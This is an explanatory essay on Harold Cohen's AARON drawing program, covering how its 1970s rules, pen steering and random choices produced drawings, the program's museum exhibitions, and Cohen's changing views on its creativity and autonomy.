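# Harold Cohen's AARON program and his changing view of machine autonomy in art

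## Harold Cohen and the start of AARON

AARON was a computer program that made drawings and, in later versions, coloured them. The British painter Harold Cohen (1928–2016) began it in the early 1970s and kept rewriting it until his death, which makes it one of the longest-running projects in artificial intelligence. Cohen worked out what he thought a person does when making an image, wrote that down as instructions for a computer, and then watched it draw things he had not planned. The program had no store of pictures to copy or rearrange. He did much of this work in public, in museums, and wrote about it for four decades. This left an unusually full record of an artist trying to find out how much of his job a machine could do without him, and of how his answer changed more than once.

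### A painter looking for rules

By the mid-1960s Cohen was among the most successful young painters in Britain. He had graduated from the Slade School of Fine Art in London in 1950. Garcia (2016), in *Harold Cohen and AARON*, places him in the generation of David Hockney and Bridget Riley. The Whitechapel Gallery in London gave him a retrospective in 1965, and the next year he and four other artists represented Britain at the Venice Biennale. His pictures were abstract, with vaguely biological shapes in colours close to those of Pop Art.

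By Cohen's later account, his interest in rules predated AARON. In a 2010 talk at the Orcas Center, *Driving the Creative Machine*, he said that all his Venice paintings started from the idea that a painter could devise a set of rules first and then follow them almost without thinking, instead of deciding everything minute by minute. He was recalling this more than forty years later, and the account fits his later career suspiciously well. But the *Refactoring (1966-74) Press Release* from Gazelli Art House, which represents his estate, discusses his paintings of 1967 and quotes him wanting "everything to be determined from the first mark", which is much the same idea.

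Cohen turned to rules because he worried about running out of ideas. His paintings of the early 1960s depended on invented material, and he began to wonder whether anyone could go on inventing for another fifty years. *When the Painter Learned to Program* (Estorick, 2017) describes how his success put him under pressure to come up with whole new "worlds" as well as new pictures. Cohen admitted in 2010 that computing never solved this problem. He still had to invent, but he was now inventing the program instead of the picture.

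### Learning to program in San Diego

In 1968 Cohen left London for the University of California, San Diego, where he had a one-year visiting professorship, according to the Digital Art Museum's *Harold Cohen*. He had seen his first computer that year at *Cybernetic Serendipity*, an exhibition at London's Institute of Contemporary Arts. Days after he arrived in California, a graduate student in the music department offered to teach him programming, an offer the student made to anyone who was not a computer scientist. Garcia identifies the student as Jef Raskin and the computer as the university's CDC 3200 mainframe. Cohen punched his instructions onto cards, handed them to an operator and waited for a printout. Finding one punctuation mistake could take days. Tom Machnik, Cohen's assistant in later life, says in the audio guide to the Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen* (2024) exhibition that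 Cohen had to go in after midnight, when nobody else was using the computer.

By 1969 Cohen was telling Jasia Reichardt, the curator of *Cybernetic Serendipity*, that he was a competent programmer and had finished his first set of fully computerised paintings.

Cohen's reasons for wanting a computer shifted over the next few years. According to Boden's *Artificial Genius* (1996), he at first imagined a kind of assistant that would execute his ideas. The text that accompanied his work at a computer conference in Las Vegas in 1971 described a search for answers to "specifically painterly problems". By January 1974 his aim was larger. In *On Purpose*, Cohen (1974) argued that a machine's output can look like art without proving much, and that one has to ask whether the machine's behaviour has something basic in common with what an artist does. He thought most computer art of the day failed this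 test. Some programs plotted curves from mathematical formulas, and others enlarged, rotated or stretched a finished drawing stored as a list of points. Neither method involved examining a half-made picture and deciding what to do next.

Cohen wanted to understand art-making, and he thought painting was a poor way to do so. Artists know how to make images but have little access to that knowledge. In *What is an Image?*, a 1979 conference paper, Cohen said his motive was to learn more about art-making than making art allows. Studying finished pictures would not explain it either. In *The Material of Symbols*, Cohen (1976) pointed out that someone analysing an existing image has the object but not the behaviour that produced it, so one plausible account is as good as another. With a program, the behaviour can be inspected and run again.

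In the autumn of 1976, while preparing for museum exhibitions, Cohen decided that a 20-inch computer screen was too small for a crowd to watch. He began building a drawing machine so that visitors could see each drawing being made as well as the finished work on paper.

### The programs before AARON

The first programs Cohen exhibited were simple. In 1972 the Los Angeles County Museum of Art showed *Three Behaviours for the Partitioning of Space*, with three kinds of maplike drawing, each produced by a different rule for growth. One kind was a maze whose lines divided the sheet without closing off any part of it, so a finger could move between any two points without crossing a line.

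Later that year, in October and November, a machine at the La Jolla Museum in California made almost 300 drawings in four weeks. People only had to change the paper and tend the pens. Gazelli Art House calls the program behind these drawings Tree-Search, and Cohen's 1974 essay describes its method. The program first lays out a grid of small cells and distributes digits among them. It starts from a 1 and tries to draw a line to a 2, from there to a 3, and so on. No digit can be a destination twice, a line that passes through a digit's cell cancels that digit, and no line may cross an existing one. When the program can find no legal destination, it backs up to the previous digit and tries again from there. The drawing is complete when the program has backed up all the way to the original 1.

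The program checks the current state of the drawing and uses the result to determine its next action. This kind of feedback mattered for everything Cohen did afterwards. He liked to compare it to turning into a narrow driveway, where a driver steers, looks and corrects rather than working out the whole path beforehand and following it with their eyes shut.

At any point the program might have up to twenty-five digits to choose from, and it chose by distance. Cohen considered having it score every candidate on several preferences at once (distance, direction, and how busy that part of the sheet already was) and adjust the weight of each one itself. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 had done something similar, improving by playing against itself. But checkers has a winner, and Cohen doubted that anyone could state what a drawing program should be improving toward. Without that, the program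 would have no basis for adjusting the weights.

### Stanford, and when AARON began

Cohen's early papers and shows led to an invitation from Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where he worked among founders of the field, including John McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum. Gazelli Art House's *Harold Cohen* dates the invitation to 1971. Cohen worked there from 1973 to 1975.

In 1973 he also went to see the petroglyphs that Native Americans had carved in Chalfant Valley, California, in ancient times. Thirteen years later he told the Los Angeles Times, for *In the Eye of the Beholder*, that he had stood before a wall of rock about fifteen feet high that curved for a hundred feet, like a theatre. Nobody knew what such carvings had meant to their makers, yet modern viewers kept finding significance in them. In *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, Cohen (1995) wrote that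 the question behind AARON was what minimum condition must be met for a set of marks to work as an image. His first answer was that the viewer must believe a human being, or something like one, made the marks on purpose. AARON was his attempt to write a program whose drawings would produce that belief.

Sources disagree about when the program began because they are dating different things. The Whitney Museum says Cohen conceived the software in the late 1960s, a date that covers all his programs from San Diego onward, and its exhibition notes treat the abstract drawings of 1972 as the earliest phase. Its audio guide dates the name to 1973, which is also the year the Digital Art Museum gives for the start of the AARON research at Stanford. Cohen wrote in 1994 only that AARON began "some time in the mid-seventies". It is most useful to date his programming from 1968 and AARON from 1973. The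 Whitney reads the name as a reference to the biblical Aaron, who spoke for his brother Moses, and so as a dig at the idea that artists pass on messages from God.

From then on, the name AARON covered a series of quite different programs. The table's dates from 1980 to 1992 follow Cohen's 1995 essay. The essay dates AARON's use of three-dimensional knowledge of the figure from 1988, while the Whitney Museum dates it from about 1989. The later dates come from the Whitney, Garcia, the Orcas Center talk and Cohen's *The Art of Self-Assembly* (2009).

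| Date | Version | Who did the colouring |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | Forerunners: maps, mazes and the La Jolla drawings | Pen lines only |
| 1973–79 | First AARON: abstract, evocative line drawings | Cohen, on some drawings |
| 1980 | Shapes that look much more like things | Cohen |
| 1985–86 | Recognisable people, then plants around them | Cohen |
| 1988 | Figures posed in three dimensions | Cohen |
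| 1992 | First colouring by the program, on screen | AARON on screen, Cohen on canvas |
| 1995 | Painting machine at the Computer Museum, Boston | AARON |
| 2001 | *KCAT*, figures for display on a screen | AARON |
| 2006 | New and far shorter colouring method | AARON |
| 2007 | *Gijon*, scenes of dense plant life | AARON |
| 2009 | Work on self-assembling forms | AARON |
| 2016 | "Fingerpainting" on a seven-foot touch screen | Cohen |

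### What kind of program it was

AARON was a rule-based program whose knowledge took the form "if this is the case, do that." Cohen wrote the rules, and the 1970s version could not add to them.

He organised those early rules as a production system, a collection of if-then rules called productions. Each production tests for some combination of conditions in the drawing so far and, if they are met, changes the drawing, which creates the conditions for another rule to apply. A toy version, much cruder than Cohen's, might have three rules: if the sheet is blank, draw a closed shape; if there is an empty closed shape, shade it; if there is a shaded shape, stop. A blank sheet meets only the first condition. Drawing the shape then meets the second, and shading it meets the third. The program finishes the drawing although no part of it contains a plan of the drawing. AARON had about three hundred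 productions by 1979, and even with fewer than that, Cohen found it hard to track what was causing what as he watched it draw.

Many of Cohen's colleagues at Stanford worked on expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, usually as rules, for other people to use. In *The Prophecies of AARON*, Lawson-Tancred (2022) groups AARON with these programs. The label partly fits, because AARON's rules held expert knowledge. But a programmer usually draws that knowledge out of an expert, whereas Cohen was both the expert and the programmer, and he did not intend to package his expertise for anyone else. Garcia quotes a 1988 passage in which Cohen suggests "expert's system" as the better term, because he used the program to extend his own knowledge.

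Unlike AARON, image generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion learn from examples, so their developers do not write rules for drawing a hand. The developers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, and a huge collection of existing pictures. A training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's output has the same regularities as the pictures. David Lisbon, who worked on the Whitney exhibition, uses fingers to explain the difference. AARON's people have five on each hand because Cohen put the number into a rule, while a generator's people have five because hands in the training pictures usually do.

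In principle, one can find the rule behind a mark in AARON's code and know who put it there. But every ability had to come from Cohen, who spent years programming abilities that a neural network learns from its data.

### Three questions in the word "creative"

People who watched AARON draw wanted to know whether it was creative. "Creative" can mean several things, and AARON fits some of those meanings much better than others.

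A program's autonomy in making a picture depends on which decisions it takes without a person, so it comes in degrees. The AARON of 1979 took no input, began with a blank sheet and determined when the drawing was done. It did not choose colours, and it could not pick out its better drawings because Cohen had given it no way of judging one against another. AARON later did the colouring, but Cohen took it back in the last version, so the program's share of the decisions did not simply grow over the years.

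An autonomous program is not necessarily original, since it could make the same picture every time. AARON was original in the sense of making pictures that had not existed before, because it never made the same drawing twice. It is less clear how much this matters, since random choices within fixed limits are enough to guarantee that no two drawings match. In 1974 Cohen called the products of such a method "family-related images", and in 1979 he compared the differences among AARON's drawings to those expected from a single human artist over a short period.

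We expect artists to develop over a long period as their work changes them. The AARON of the 1970s did not develop in this way, because it kept no memory of past drawings and its rules stayed the same after each one. The program changed enormously between 1973 and 2016 because Cohen looked at what it had drawn, became dissatisfied and rewrote the code. The question he found hardest to settle was whether a program could ever do this for itself.

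## How the 1970s program made drawings

By 1979 AARON could fill a blank sheet with shapes that most viewers took for creatures in a landscape, although none of its rules dealt with creatures or landscapes. Cohen explained how in *What is an Image?*, his conference paper of that year. The program had about three hundred rules, called productions, and used no stored shapes, input or memory of earlier drawings.

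### Three distinctions

Cohen built the program on three distinctions he assumed were basic to human perception: figure and ground, open and closed, inside and outside. A figure is a shape that stands out from the ground, the surface around it. A circle is closed because its line encloses an area, while a cross or a zigzag is open. A closed form has an inside and an outside. AARON applied these distinctions only to its own drawings, since it had no camera or other means of viewing the world.

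In *The Material of Symbols* (1976), Cohen admitted that he had chosen the three abilities largely by intuition, and that another set of simple ones might have worked as well. He found some justification in the fact that young children can tell closed forms from open ones well before they can tell circles from triangles. He also noted that people have drawn mazes for a very long time, and he thought mazes were fascinating because it is so hard to see at a glance whether they are open or closed.

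A drawing class gave Cohen some evidence that people draw by rules they are unaware of. His students made pictures by joining dots that a classmate had scattered on the page. They produced thirty-four drawings with between one and two hundred dots in each, and only five dots in the whole set had more than three lines attached. The students had not noticed this, and a few resented the suggestion that they had followed any rules. After the class discussed it, their later drawings contained many more dots with more than three lines. Because the habit changed so easily, it is weak evidence for the universal human patterns Cohen was looking for.

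The distinctions help explain why viewers saw scenes. Cohen argued in 1979 that closed forms have a special authority in a picture, perhaps because they seem to refer to objects. Open lines can have a similar effect when they are alone, but next to closed forms they become a kind of connective tissue. Viewers see marks inside a closed form as details of it or markings on it. Cohen thought this was why people recognise a face in so many closed outlines with a few marks loosely arranged inside. A program that puts all these elements on one sheet can therefore draw what looks like a scene without having any information about scenes.

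### The levels of the program

Cohen sorted the productions into levels and named the levels in capitals.

| Level | What its rules settle |
|---|---|
| ARTWORK | How to start, how to spread detail over the sheet, when to stop |
| MAPPING | Where there is room for a figure, and whether a proposed figure fits |
| PLANNING | What kind of figure to draw, and what to add to it |
| LINES | Where each line starts and ends, which way it faces at both points, and how wiggly it is |
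| SECTORS | The next temporary destination along the line |
| CURVES | The pen's next small movements |

Decisions at a higher level limit what the lower levels can do, but Cohen wrote that there was "no conceptual homunculus sitting on the top" with a blueprint. MAPPING and PLANNING have no fixed ranking. Sometimes PLANNING chooses a figure and calls on MAPPING to find space for it. At other times, MAPPING finds a space first and PLANNING chooses what to put there. MAPPING can also reject a figure when the space is too small or the wrong shape.

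The condition half of a production tests for up to five or six things. The action half can carry out any number of actions, including a jump to another level. Many productions do very little by themselves, and drawing a single line takes twenty or thirty of them on at least three levels. Cohen divided the work into such small steps so that many different situations could use the same actions, and so that a higher level could interrupt at any point to reassess. He also wanted the program's structure to reflect how he thought people draw, with their attention constantly shifting between the whole and the details.

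The program's drawings depended heavily on how crowded each part of the sheet was. Before drawing the first line, the program "roughened" the surface by marking some areas as unavailable for new figures, although a figure that started elsewhere could grow into them. This made the density of detail change as sharply as possible across the sheet. Cohen believed that pictures convince people largely through such changes, because human vision imposes a similar pattern on what people see.

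### One figure from start to finish

Suppose AARON has drawn eight figures, most of them open, and the last was a zigzag. One of the sample rules that Cohen printed now applies. In paraphrase:

- **If** this is the first stage of a new figure, the last figure was open, the drawing has at least *n* figures, at least *q* of them are open, and at least *t* units of space are available,
- **then** make this figure closed, and work out the specifications for its shape.

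The rule keeps open figures from dominating the sheet, but it contains only the conditions and the action. It includes neither that purpose nor a reason for preferring a mixture of open and closed figures.

The program sets the specifications by weighted random choice. In Cohen's sample for a closed loop, it chooses two sides 50% of the time, which makes a simple loop, and three sides 32% of the time. It also chooses the proportions. Half the time they fall between 1:4 and 1:6, which makes the loop long and thin, and 12% of the time they fall between 3:4 and 7:8, which makes it nearly as wide as it is long. If the two choices are independent, about 6% of closed loops are both simple and nearly as wide as they are long.

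MAPPING finds a space for the loop. LINES then gives each line a start point, an end point and a direction at each, and SECTORS and CURVES steer the pen between them. At this stage the program has determined that the form will be closed, but the exact outline depends on the steering. The AARON of the 1970s made all its closed forms by driving the pen along a path that returned to where it began. Cohen later had it draw outlines around a core figure.

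When the loop is complete, control returns to PLANNING for what Cohen called a second development. The rules now test the loop's size, proportions and complexity, and what is near it. They can divide the loop, shade it, attach another closed form to it, or draw a closed or open form inside it. A long, thin loop would have ruled out some of these options, but this one has plenty of room, so suppose the choice is a smaller closed form inside. MAPPING checks that the form fits, and the pen draws it.

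A closed form with another closed form inside it meets the conditions of a third rule, which shades the whole figure. Cohen labelled the rule's three versions a boulder with a hole in it, a flat shape with a hole, and a penumbra. He used these names for the reader's convenience, and the program attached no such descriptions to anything. No figure in the 1979 version went beyond three developments, so this one is finished.

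If the pen is about to run into another figure, avoidance rules change its course, because AARON has to stay out of the territory of anything already on the sheet. The program can also leave a figure half-drawn while it does something else. Some figures start out "uncommitted", as a line or a tangle of lines that the program may close later. In other cases it reserves a space for a closed form but never draws the outline, and later marks inside the space define the form.

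All of these tests required a record of the drawing, since AARON could not look at the paper. The program divided the sheet into a coarse grid and stored a code in each cell. The code recorded which figure was there and what the cell held, such as part of a closed form, a junction of lines, or unused space inside a figure. Cohen had also tried a more elaborate record of how the lines connected, but found it tiresome to update and used it less and less. In December 1978 he was still writing a replacement, with a grid of 90 by 160 cells and a limit of 32 figures. On a drawing sixteen feet long, this grid could misplace a point by up to about seven-eighths of an inch, which he thought was accurate enough for avoiding a completed figure.

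This record also limited the rules Cohen could add, because a rule can respond only to differences that the program has stored. He had not known at the outset which differences would matter. He gave this limit as one reason figures stopped at three developments, and added that he had temporarily run out of insights into how people build up an image.

### Steering the pen

In AARON, a line's beginning and end are set before its path. SECTORS sets a temporary destination, which Cohen called a signpost, to bring the pen closer to the end and to the right angle of approach. CURVES then makes the pen veer towards the signpost. The pen need not reach it, because once it is near enough, SECTORS sets another one further on. Cohen compared this process to a driver turning into a narrow driveway.

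The program corrected its course only when its errors grew large enough that it might miss its destination. In 1976 Cohen reported that he could change the character of the line, its "handwriting", by adjusting how often the program checked its position, how suddenly it corrected its course, and how often it set a new destination.

The oldest surviving piece of his code is an early version of this method. Tom Machnik found it in 2023 on a faded strip of teletype paper in an old notebook. In *Paul Cohen discusses the role played by feedback and randomness*, Paul Cohen describes how he deciphered the code and rewrote it in a modern programming language. This version draws a line as a chain of segments of equal length. For each segment, it finds the direction of the destination and deviates from it by a random angle within a range Paul Cohen calls a wedge. This alone usually makes the pen overshoot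 and end up in a rough spiral. To prevent that, the program narrows the wedge when the pen is well off course and close to its destination, and leaves it wide when the pen still has plenty of distance to recover.

The closer the pen is to its destination, the more sharply it has to turn to correct an error. In a made-up example, a one-inch segment drawn 20 degrees off course leaves the pen about a third of an inch to one side. To reach the destination, it now has to aim about 2 degrees to the other side of the original direction if it started ten inches away, but about 18 degrees if it started two inches away, which shows up as a sharp bend.

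Without the random errors, the line would be perfectly straight and there would be nothing to correct. Harold Cohen wanted the corrections to show because they suggest that someone is trying to get somewhere. This is somewhat artificial, as Paul Cohen acknowledges. The program adds the errors it then corrects, and the corrections have nothing to do with the state of the picture.

The drawing machine that Cohen began in 1976 was a turtle, a small two-wheeled robot that carried a pen over paper on the floor, and it had real errors to correct. According to Cohen, each wheel had its own stepping motor, which turns in small, equal increments. When one wheel turned faster than the other, the turtle drew an arc whose radius depended on the ratio of the two speeds. It could also spin on the spot and then go straight, as an ordinary plotter would, but Cohen thought it made no sense to use a machine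 that drove like a car in that way. He rewrote the pen rules so that they produced wheel speeds directly. To his surprise, the program became much simpler, and the lines looked more like freehand drawing.

Each command to the turtle took two calculations. The program first set the ratio of the wheel speeds from the angle between the turtle's heading and the signpost and the fraction of the journey left. It then used this ratio and the size of the space for the figure to set how far the turtle would travel before the next check. The pen could go further between checks on a gentle curve than on a tight one, and it moved more carefully near the end of a line. The calculations didn't need much precision because each wheel had only fifteen speeds, from fast forward to fast reverse.

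The turtle soon drifted off course, so Cohen gave it a sonar system that located it to within about a fifth of an inch. After each movement, the program used the turtle's actual position to choose the next one. If someone picked the turtle up mid-drawing and put it down in the wrong place, it could find its way back and face the right direction.

Cohen was convinced that the whole program depended on a believable freehand line, but viewers seem to have been less particular. According to his notes to the 1979 paper, AARON shaded its figures with mechanical straight lines for about two years because this was faster, and only two people ever remarked on the inconsistency.

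### Randomness within limits

AARON made random choices throughout a drawing, yet it produced orderly drawings that its programmer had never seen. Many people found the randomness and the order hard to reconcile. According to Cohen, they believed that a machine either does exactly what someone has programmed it to do or behaves at random.

Cohen called a choice "random" if nobody could predict it from the choices before it. A random choice could still be confined to a range, and in AARON the ranges were narrow. When he added a new decision to the program, he usually started with wide limits and then tightened them until the range was quite small. The limits could also vary with conditions in the drawing. Cohen told the Los Angeles Times in 1986 that when the program has no basis for a choice, "anything between this and this will do".

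Cohen contrasted this with the rule "If you don't know what to do, do anything", which he thought no good artist follows. In his view, an artist first sets a range of equally good options, then leaves the choice among them to chance. He gave the example of Leonardo, who recommended throwing a dirty sponge at a clean panel to make the first mark easier. Cohen suspected that Leonardo became rather good at throwing the sponge. He also cited Rubens, who painted the heads and hands in some pictures and left the clothing and landscape to assistants. This made the results less predictable, but the assistants were skilled artists who shared Rubens's concerns, so they were unlikely to do something absurd.

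Randomness gave Cohen a great deal of variety without the burden of constant invention, which he had hoped to escape as a painter. It also made the program's rules look more complex than they were. He thought human artists benefit from chance in another way, because unexpected situations demand closer attention, but he admitted that this meant little for a program.

Unlike a painter, AARON did not set its own limits. Leonardo could look at the stains his sponge made and throw it differently the next time. AARON's limits changed with conditions in the drawing, but only by rules that Cohen had written and the program could not improve. Cohen said that anything more sophisticated would need some view of whether the work was going well or badly, and AARON had none. The program made thousands of small decisions without a person, but Cohen had determined in advance what would count as an acceptable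 one.

### Kassel and Amsterdam

Cohen did not think anyone could test the program in isolation. He thought that if it took over part of an artist's work, its drawings had to satisfy people who knew art, by the standards they applied to other art. He therefore took AARON to two museum audiences. According to *Harold Cohen Unique* (Nake, 2019), it drew at Documenta 6, part of a large international exhibition series in Kassel, Germany, from 24 June to 2 October 1977, and at the Stedelijk Museum in Amsterdam from 25 November 1977 to 8 January 1978. Cohen put the combined audience at almost half a million. He presumably meant everyone who attended the exhibitions, since he gives no count of those who stopped at the machine.

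The computer stood in full view, and drawings appeared continuously on a screen as well as on paper. In Kassel, Cohen fenced off a large area of floor for the turtle, hung its drawings on the wall and coloured them by hand. The installation had many technical problems. Nake, himself a pioneer of computer art, writes that the turtle crawled "more badly than well", and that as far as he knows none of its Kassel drawings survive. Cohen was happier with the Amsterdam installation.

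The *Amsterdam Suite*, lithographs of AARON's drawings that Cohen coloured in pencil, gives some idea of the style. In the audio guide to the Whitney Museum exhibition, Paul Cohen compares the prints to pond water under a microscope, full of bacteria and bugs.

Cohen later described what visitors told him. Almost everyone assumed at first that the "real" artist had made the drawings beforehand and somehow fed them to the machine. When they learned otherwise, they began to talk about the machine as if it were a human artist. Most saw landscapes inhabited by animals, fish, birds and bugs in the drawings, and many stood for a long time telling one another what the machine was drawing. One visitor concluded that it came from San Francisco because it had just drawn Twin Peaks, a pair of hills in the city. A very few insisted that the drawings were random squiggles.

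Cohen (1982) recalled in *How to Make a Drawing* that visitors in several countries had asked him, in tones ranging from wonder to outrage, who was making the drawings, who was responsible, and whether the program was an artist. Menezes (2017), in *Delving into coding*, adds that people wondered if the machine was thinking when it stopped between movements to calculate its next step.

Cohen did not treat this as an experiment and kept no formal records of the hundreds of conversations. He argued that a scientific set-up would have distorted what people expected from an art museum, and so the meaning of the results. That is a fair point, but it leaves only his recollection of what strangers said to him about his own work, many of them just after hearing him explain it. His reports are good evidence that people readily saw things in the drawings, since he gives specific examples and mentions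 the sceptics, but they cannot establish how many people did so or how much his explanations influenced them.

It is hard to tell whether people were responding to the drawings or to the turtle, the robot that made them. Nake says Cohen noticed that visitors were more interested in the turtle than in what it drew. Menezes says Cohen retired it because it was too friendly and distracted people from the program. He did not do so immediately, since Garcia records it at work in the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art in 1979.

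More useful evidence comes from exhibitions where Cohen framed the drawings and hung them without mentioning a computer. He reported that nobody asked where they came from and that they got the responses one would expect from museum-goers. With no robot to watch, people took the drawings as ordinary art, which fits his theory that viewers assume a human maker unless something prevents it. However, a frame on a gallery wall is itself a strong reason to assume a human maker.

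### The personality in the drawings

Visitors in 1977 broadly agreed that the machine was good-natured and even witty, and that its drawings were droll. Some who knew Cohen's paintings from the 1960s thought they recognised his hand. This puzzled Cohen, who had never consciously used his earlier work as a model. He knew of nothing in the program that would produce a personality, and would not have known how to give it a different one. In 1982 he was still unconvinced about the resemblance, because he saw an innocence in the drawings that he did not associate with his own work.

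In 1979 Cohen attributed the program's personality to the complexity of the whole program, not to any part of it. He suggested that any sufficiently complex program would develop one. He could think of only one effect that he could trace with certainty to a single production. A certain type of junction in a wandering horizontal line always made people see a landscape, as long as the branch went below the line.

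Paul Cohen has a simpler explanation for some of it. When he uses the freehand line method in his own small projects, he finds that any drawing takes on a familiar "Harold Cohen" character. If the line alone can do this, the look of the drawings did not depend entirely on three hundred interacting rules. Harold Cohen's remark about adjusting the "handwriting" also suggests this. But a style of line does not explain wit, still less a story about fish and birds. Those probably owe more to the mixture of open and closed forms and to the people looking at them.

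Cohen's theory gave viewers a large role. It required only that they believe someone had made the marks on purpose and that the marks show signs of human-like perception. The maker did not actually have to want to communicate. AARON made full use of what viewers were already inclined to believe, and Cohen openly acknowledged that some parts of the program, such as the freehand line, existed mainly to sustain an illusion.

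### Independent, but "not an artist"

In *What is an Image?* Cohen came to two conclusions about AARON that can look contradictory. He called it a "complete and functionally independent entity" that could generate different drawings endlessly and autonomously, but a few paragraphs later he wrote that "AARON is not an artist". It took over only some of the functions that normally require an artist.

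AARON made each drawing from start to finish without human help, so it had considerable autonomy within a drawing. But an artist also chooses which drawings are worth keeping and changes direction from one work to the next. Cohen could easily imagine a further level above ARTWORK, which he called EXHIBITION, to handle deliberate changes between drawings, but he had not built it.

Cohen was not content to call AARON a tool. In 1982 he said that a hammer is a tool, but asked whether the word still fits a hammer that goes round a building site, finds every nail that sticks out and hits it. He preferred to think of AARON as a sort of assistant, though an odd one. Unlike Rubens's assistants, who could see what a Rubens was supposed to look like, AARON could not learn by looking at Cohen's work.

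AARON's biggest gap was judgement. Cohen wrote that it had "no critical judgment" and that he had never aimed to give it any.

The Whitney Museum's wall text for its 2024 exhibition, by contrast, describes shapes that develop through feedback inside the system, which "evaluates the 'success' of a composition". It also says that AARON tries to satisfy criteria such as a good distribution of large and small items, some close together and others further apart.

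The 1979 version of AARON constantly checked its work as it drew. It tested whether a form had closed, whether there was room for another inside it, whether the sheet had too many open figures, and whether there was enough on the sheet to stop. These checks shaped the composition, and one could say, in a narrow sense, that a figure succeeded if it passed them. But every finished drawing had passed them, including the dull ones, and the program had no test for ranking finished drawings or rejecting one.

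The wall text also covers several decades at once. It mentions stored information about the size, shape and position of real objects, which the 1970s version did not have. In December 1982 Cohen still described criteria that a program could apply to its own performance as a future step for AARON's successor. Even in 2007, in a passage quoted by Menezes, he wished that AARON could tell him which of its images to print. Cohen's flat denial of critical judgement describes the program that drew in Kassel and Amsterdam better than the wall text does.

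By about 1979 Cohen was losing interest in the program, just as demand for its work was growing. He had patched it for five years and completely rewritten it three times. He wanted more originality from it but had concluded that its structure would never allow this.

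## Cohen's 1976 answer on whether AARON was creative

Cohen wrote down his reservations about the program in 1976, the year before he took it to Kassel. That August he presented *The Material of Symbols* at a symposium on symbols at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. He realized from the questions afterwards that he had explained one of his main ideas badly. Someone also asked him, not for the first time, whether he was offering the program as a model of human creative behaviour, a sort of automated Harold Cohen. Cohen left the paper as it was and added a long postscript, which contains most of what he had to say on the subject.

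### Judging by the pictures

Cohen started with how AARON differed from people, who live among objects and learn from experience. The program had no information about objects, and its rules did not change when it made a drawing. Cohen thought these differences made its performance both different from a person's and less than a person's.

For Cohen, whether AARON was creative depended on what the word meant. If we call people creative because they make a great many original images, he wrote, then the program was "extremely creative". Cohen, who had shown paintings at the Venice Biennale, thought its drawings were probably as good and as original as any he had made himself, and he could not come close to matching its output.

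Cohen rejected the test because it was based only on products. He proposed setting aside everything artists do for the public, including making objects to sell, seeking approval or fame, and producing propaganda for a religion or an economic system. He then asked why artists would still make images. Everybody builds internal representations of the world, he answered, but for most people this happens in the background. He thought artists work on theirs deliberately and keep reformulating them, as scientists, philosophers and mathematicians do. Artists are also, in his view, unusually preoccupied with representation itself, the way one thing can stand for another. He saw the finished object as a means of developing these internal representations. In 1974 Cohen had described something similar as a loop, in which the artist uses art to modify the artist who uses art, and so on.

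He stated this definition more than he argued for it. He did argue against the rival idea that art exists mainly to communicate. On that view, he wrote, art is like a noisy telephone network, with the viewer straining to reconstruct the original message. Yet the petroglyphs of California and Nevada strongly affected people who could not know what the carvings had meant. That is a good reason to doubt that art is mainly a way of sending messages, but it does not show that art is mainly a way of developing one's picture of the world. Setting aside churches, patrons and buyers also leaves out many artists' actual reasons for working.

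### Legal moves

Cohen described art as an endless exploratory game based on the fact that things can stand for other things. He wrote that the program "plays the legal moves in the current game" but does not develop new states of the game.

In the comparison with chess, Cohen seems to have meant the state of the game itself, which covers what moves exist and what matters in choosing between them. The comparison is confusing if "state" is taken to mean the position on the board, because every legal move changes that, just as every line AARON drew changed the state of its drawing. A chess program can play a million games without adding a piece or changing how the knight moves. AARON could likewise go on combining open forms, closed forms and shading forever without adding anything to that stock. Paul Cohen, writing in the digital art magazine Right Click Save in 2026, explains that the program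 produces an endless stream of original pictures that all share a family resemblance, and that the program has to change to produce a new family.

AARON also had no measure of "better", since art, unlike chess or checkers, has no winner. But the 1976 objection would apply even to a program that had one, because playing a fixed game perfectly does nothing to develop the game.

### Epimorphs and the dot exercise

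Cohen had badly explained his idea that parts of the program describe what its world is like rather than tell it what to do. He had called these parts "protocols", and his listeners took them for more rules. In the postscript he renamed them "epimorphs". An epimorph is an issue that a maker believes is important in some domain, and so is part of what the maker believes the domain is like. Cohen's examples for AARON were territory, containment, repetition, and whether a form is open or closed. No single production rule expresses an epimorph. References to closure, for instance, appeared throughout the program, in both the conditions and the actions of its rules.

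Cohen had two examples of people drawing under changed rules. Karin and Sherry, seven-year-old twins, normally drew as most Western children do. He gave them sheets of dots and asked them to make pictures by joining the dots. One asked if she could leave some dots out, and the other asked if she could use them as eyes. Karin signed her name in joined-up dots, which Cohen took as a witty comment on the nature of drawing. She also drew a sharply observed bird, half an hour after drawing a duck that looked to him like a toy. He concluded that the duck came from learning what drawings are supposed to look like. This was one afternoon with two children, and only Cohen judged the results.

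The other example was the drawing class whose habits with dots he had already used as evidence of unconscious rules. The exercise began when a struggling student remarked that drawing was "just a question of getting from one point to another". Cohen took up the remark and had the students supply the points for one another. When the drawings were on the wall, and before anyone discussed them, he asked the students to write down the rules they had followed. They all wrote the same three:

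- If you can see an image in the dots, draw a line around it.
- If you can't, draw closed figures anyway.
- If you can't do either, fake it.

Faking it meant filling the space with zigzags, short straight lines and other open marks.

Nobody mentioned how many lines could meet at a dot, although over 99.5% of the dots had three lines or fewer. The students also had an unstated rule against crossing lines. A few who had let two lines cross, which created an extra dot, reported a strong sense of having done something wrong. The class agreed unanimously not to count these crossings as junctions of four lines, which helped keep the number of exceptions down.

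The low numbers may be explainable without a hidden rule. A closed outline drawn through a set of dots has exactly two lines meeting at each dot, and a branch adds a third, so the rules the students wrote down would produce much of the pattern anyway. Their discomfort about crossings is better evidence of a hidden rule, because they were reacting to a breach of a rule nobody had stated.

Cohen was more interested in the effect of the discussion, which made junctions an issue although nobody said what a good junction would be. The students' later drawings had more crowded junctions and followed new rules, which were more complicated than the old ones and almost as consistent. Each of these rules could be written as an if-then production, but the idea that junctions were worth thinking about was on a higher level than any of them. The students had acquired a new epimorph, and the new rules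 came out of it.

AARON could not acquire one by itself, but Cohen could add one, which he compared to adding a whole complex of concepts to a person's model of the world. The drawings became much more complex each time he did. The students had also needed help, since their teacher had drawn their attention to the junctions, but they then worked out for themselves what to do about them. AARON needed Cohen to write those rules too.

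### The part of art-making AARON did

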